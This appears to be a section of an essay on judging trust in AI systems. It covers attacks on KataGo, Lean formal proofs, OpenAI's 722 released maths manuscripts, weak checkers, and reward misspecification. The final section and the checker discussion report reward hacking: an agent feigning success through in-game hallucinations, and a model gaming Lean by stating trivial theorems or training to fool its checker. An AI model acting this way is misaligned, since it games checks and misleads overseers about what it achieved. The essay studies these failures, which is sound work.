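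Testers can search for weaknesses before anyone else does. This gives better evidence than ordinary games, but the 3/n upper bound on the failure rate does not apply when n is the number of failed attacks, because attackers learn from earlier attempts. KataGo's defences held against the original attacker and then failed against retrained ones.

### Checking the answer

A reliable way to check an answer can make the system's record irrelevant. If a program reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can confirm it by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing how the program found them and even if it has been wrong a hundred times before. In chess, a player can confirm a forced checkmate in three moves by trying every reply, but has no comparable way to confirm that giving up a pawn will lead to an advantage 40 moves later.

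Formal proof takes this idea furthest. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column, a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one mechanically. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs as code. It checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. For example, if the proof has established A, and also that A implies B, the next line may state B.

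If the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as written follows from Lean's axioms, unless the software has a bug. This holds whether a person or a neural network wrote the proof.

Lean checks a proof against the formal statement as written, which may not match the intended theorem. For example, the ternary Goldbach conjecture, one of the theorems the column discusses, states that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, as in 11 = 3 + 3 + 5. If the code mistakenly counted every odd number as prime, any odd number n would be 1 + 1 + (n − 2), and Lean would accept a one-line proof of this trivial statement. A person therefore has to read the formal statement, every definition it depends on, and any extra axioms the proof assumes. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, but it takes an expert.

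A formal proof also doesn't show that anyone understands why the theorem is true. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central result in algebra, took tens of thousands of pages, and according to Quanta Magazine, no human had fully understood it. In November 2026, the start-up Axiom Math announced that its AI had formalised the proof. The company reported finding 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. The formal version gives mathematicians a better reason to believe the theorem, but it hasn't necessarily helped anyone understand it.

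AI has made it much faster to formalise proofs so that computers can check them. In May 2026, Meta claimed in a paper to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but the results were full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code, and experts concluded that this formalisation worked. By November, Anthropic said it could do the same job in 30 hours.

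### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing an unreleased model's claimed results on 372 open problems. This is a large test of what happens when people can check some of a system's work without understanding it.

OpenAI's announcement *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* does not report a test of learning without human data. It does not describe how the company trained the model, but models of this kind usually start with pre-training on internet data, as Dharna and colleagues note, and this one writes papers in English that cite human mathematicians.

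Only some of the results came with formal proofs, and the published counts differ. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figure of 300 main results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives 42%. Since 300 is about 42% of 722, the last two figures probably count manuscripts and the first counts problems.

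Leech and colleagues add that, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They also note that OpenAI claimed complete solutions to only 63% of the 372 problems, and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

One day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof (thezvi, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). Three withdrawals are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that the manuscripts are not independent trials, because one mistake can spread to every result that builds on it.

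OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to correcting an outdated citation. In Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Alex Townsend of Cornell University says the company should have announced the formally verified results first. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, an expert on formalisation, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal proof.

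Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. In late November, these were still more than half of the total, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

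Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. The company gave the model about 4,000 problems. About 9% of them (372) have results, and about 6% have claimed complete solutions. A list of the failures would show mathematicians where the model tends to go wrong, so they could check its work in those areas first. This would help only with results that Lean has not verified.

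Even a correct result can be hard to use if nobody can follow it. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

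OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the results. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the group stressed that its involvement did not validate the results and described publication as a first step towards human understanding. In The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and return to a science "that centres human understanding".

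Others were delighted. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said one of the proofs would have earned a human author "an instant Fields Medal", the highest honour in mathematics.

These mathematicians partly disagree about what a proof is for. An engineer who wants to use a theorem about fluid flow needs to know that the theorem is true and that its assumptions hold. A formal proof is enough to show that the theorem is true, if its statement has been read carefully. A mathematician often wants the method, to solve other problems. In September, after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, 28 Fields medalists warned in an open letter that using open problems as tests for AI could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 other mathematicians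 have signed the letter. Checking the solutions cannot answer this objection, because it applies even if they are correct.

### Looking inside, and asking a weaker checker

Examining a system's internals could in principle reveal how it will behave in situations that have not yet arisen, which a track record cannot do. If researchers had traced how KataGo judges whether a group of stones is safe, they might have predicted that it would fail on large rings. Instead, an attacker found the weakness first, and researchers still cannot fully explain it.

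By 2026, researchers could trace some specific faults, as Gupta and colleagues did for models that give in to a user's wrong suggestion. But Gupta and colleagues knew which fault they were looking for and could produce it at will. A similar search for unknown faults has no obvious stopping point. Most of the patterns that an automatic method found in AlphaZero's later layers remain unexplained, so an inspection that found no faults would cover only the parts researchers understood. Finding a fault is therefore a stronger reason to distrust a system than finding none is to trust it.

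Another option is to have a weaker system or a person review a stronger system's answers. Evidence that this works was still limited in 2026. OpenAI's prover-verifier games and their follow-up used only easy problems with an answer key. People reviewing a stronger AI's suggestions have made the results worse on average.

A weak checker can be useful and still make results worse. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 950 right. The checker flags 80% of the wrong answers as wrong, but also 10% of the right ones. It therefore flags 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones.

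| | Checker accepts | Checker objects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 855 | 95 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 40 |

Only 10 of the 865 accepted answers are wrong, an error rate of about 1.2%, compared with 5% for all the system's answers. But most of the checker's objections are mistaken. If a person replaces the 135 disputed answers with their own and gets 60% of them right, the total is 855 + 81 = 936 right answers, fewer than the 950 the system gets right alone. The checker helps if people can set the disputed answers aside or pass them to someone better qualified, but does harm if its judgement always overrides the system's.

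The numbers also hold only if the system did not train against this checker. If it did, training would favour wrong answers that the checker accepts, and the 10 in the table would grow. OpenAI dealt with this in its games by retraining the verifier in every round.

### Are human experts any less opaque?

Patients trust surgeons without being able to inspect their brains, and often without understanding their explanations. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) argues that critics of neural networks compare them with an inflated idea of human competence, a bias he calls anthropofabulation. The idea comes from comparative psychology, where researchers long guarded against overestimating how much animals resemble humans, and only later took seriously the opposite mistake of dismissing whatever did not look human.

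Buckner considers four common complaints about neural networks: that they need too much data, that small changes to an image can fool them, that nobody can interpret them, and that they exploit their rewards instead of learning real solutions. He answers the third by arguing that human decision-making is opaque too, and the fourth by arguing that people notoriously exploit rewards too. He concludes only that a fair comparison has to examine humans as critically as machines, not that neural networks think as people do.

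Some of the evidence from games and mathematics supports him. In the Hanabi research, people's accounts of how they played were a poor guide to what they actually did. Mathematicians relied for years on a classification of finite simple groups that none of them fully understood. If opacity alone made trust unjustified, much of our trust in human expertise would be unjustified too.

But people have reasons beyond results to trust an opaque human expert. A patient can assume that a surgeon does not want them to die, because the two share many motives. The surgeon can also lose their licence, and has colleagues who can recognise a bad decision. Above all, people know roughly how other people fail, so they know to seek a second opinion when a doctor is tired or working outside their speciality.

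This knowledge lets people use a human expert's record to predict how the expert will perform in new situations. A professional Go player who has won a hundred games will almost certainly not lose a huge group of stones without noticing the danger, even if no such group appeared in any of those games. That inference was wrong for KataGo. Its record in ordinary games was excellent, but nobody knew which unfamiliar positions it would process like the ones it handled well. A second opinion from another copy of the same program is also less useful, because the copy would make the same mistake. Even four separately developed Go programs lost to the same method of attack.

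Buckner argues that in some apparent failures of this kind, the network's verdict on a misleading image may in fact be correct. This is possible with images because the "right" label depends partly on human judgement. The argument doesn't apply to KataGo, because the rules of Go determine whether the stones are captured.

Accountability is easier to provide than shared motives, since the people who build and sell a system can answer for its output. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published in August 2026 to present ten earlier results, states that the company's model generated the arguments but that "we take responsibility for their correctness". OpenAI's staff had helped to prepare those manuscripts and formalise the proofs. For the October release, the company described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some of the unformalised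 results might have problems. Taking responsibility for correctness gives a company a reason to check its results, but this is hard to maintain when a system produces results faster than anyone can check them.

Buckner's argument shows that opacity alone does not make trust unjustified, but not that an excellent record should count as much for a machine as for a person. A system that learned without human data has even less in common with people than one that learned from them, so it needs more testing in unusual situations, or a reliable check on its answers, to justify the same degree of trust.

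### When the reward is wrong

All of this evidence concerns how well a system does its task. If people specify the reward badly, a system can score very well and still do something nobody wanted. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot that earns more reward when less clutter is visible. It could earn that reward by putting everything away or by pushing things under the table.

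AI systems have exploited flaws in their rewards many times in practice. In one of the 26 cases that Dharna and colleagues collected, an agent in a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations within the game to feign success. Exploits like this can work when a reward depends on signs of success, such as what the game displays, instead of on success itself. A person with the same task would probably never think of this exploit, so a programmer might not think to rule it out.

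Human examples can make such exploits rarer. The formula for staying near human behaviour, π(a) ∝ h(a) × exp(v(a)/λ), shows by how much. Suppose the intended action earns a reward of 0.6, an exploit earns 1.0, and people choose the exploit once in a thousand times.

| Reference policy | λ | How often the system uses the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Human behaviour | 0.1 | 5% |
| Human behaviour | 0.05 | 75% |
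| Both actions equally likely | 0.1 | 98% |

The last row roughly describes a system that starts with no human examples. Nothing in its starting point makes the exploit less likely than the intended action, so its behaviour depends almost entirely on which action earns the higher reward. The middle row shows that the protection from human data can be weak, since halving λ is enough to turn an occasional exploit into the usual behaviour.

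The same penalty for departing from human behaviour also discourages good ideas. AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences and the agent's hallucinations both earned more reward, but the penalty would discourage them equally because people rarely or never did either. Only the reward can distinguish them, so a system without human examples depends on the reward being right. In Go, the reward is right because it is given for winning, which is exactly what the players want. KataGo's losses came from misjudging certain positions, not from a badly chosen goal.

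Dharna and colleagues conclude that models pre-trained on human text from the internet still exploit their rewards, and that the models' greater abilities can make the exploits worse.

Even a fixed check can reward the wrong thing. If one model writes both the formal statement of a theorem and its proof, and earns a reward whenever Lean accepts the result, it can succeed most easily by writing a statement that is trivial to prove, even though Lean is working perfectly. Comparing the formal statement with the original problem therefore checks whether the model was rewarded for the right thing, as well as whether the theorem is the intended one.

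Silver and Sutton expect people to correct a badly chosen reward gradually, as its effects appear. Developers can look for those effects early by examining the attempts that earned the most reward, which will often include an exploit. A person watching a recording of a video game would probably recognise one, but this would be much harder in a task where the best strategies also look strange. Commentators mistook one of AlphaGo's safe, winning moves for a blunder, and a reviewer could just as easily mistake an exploit for a good strategy.
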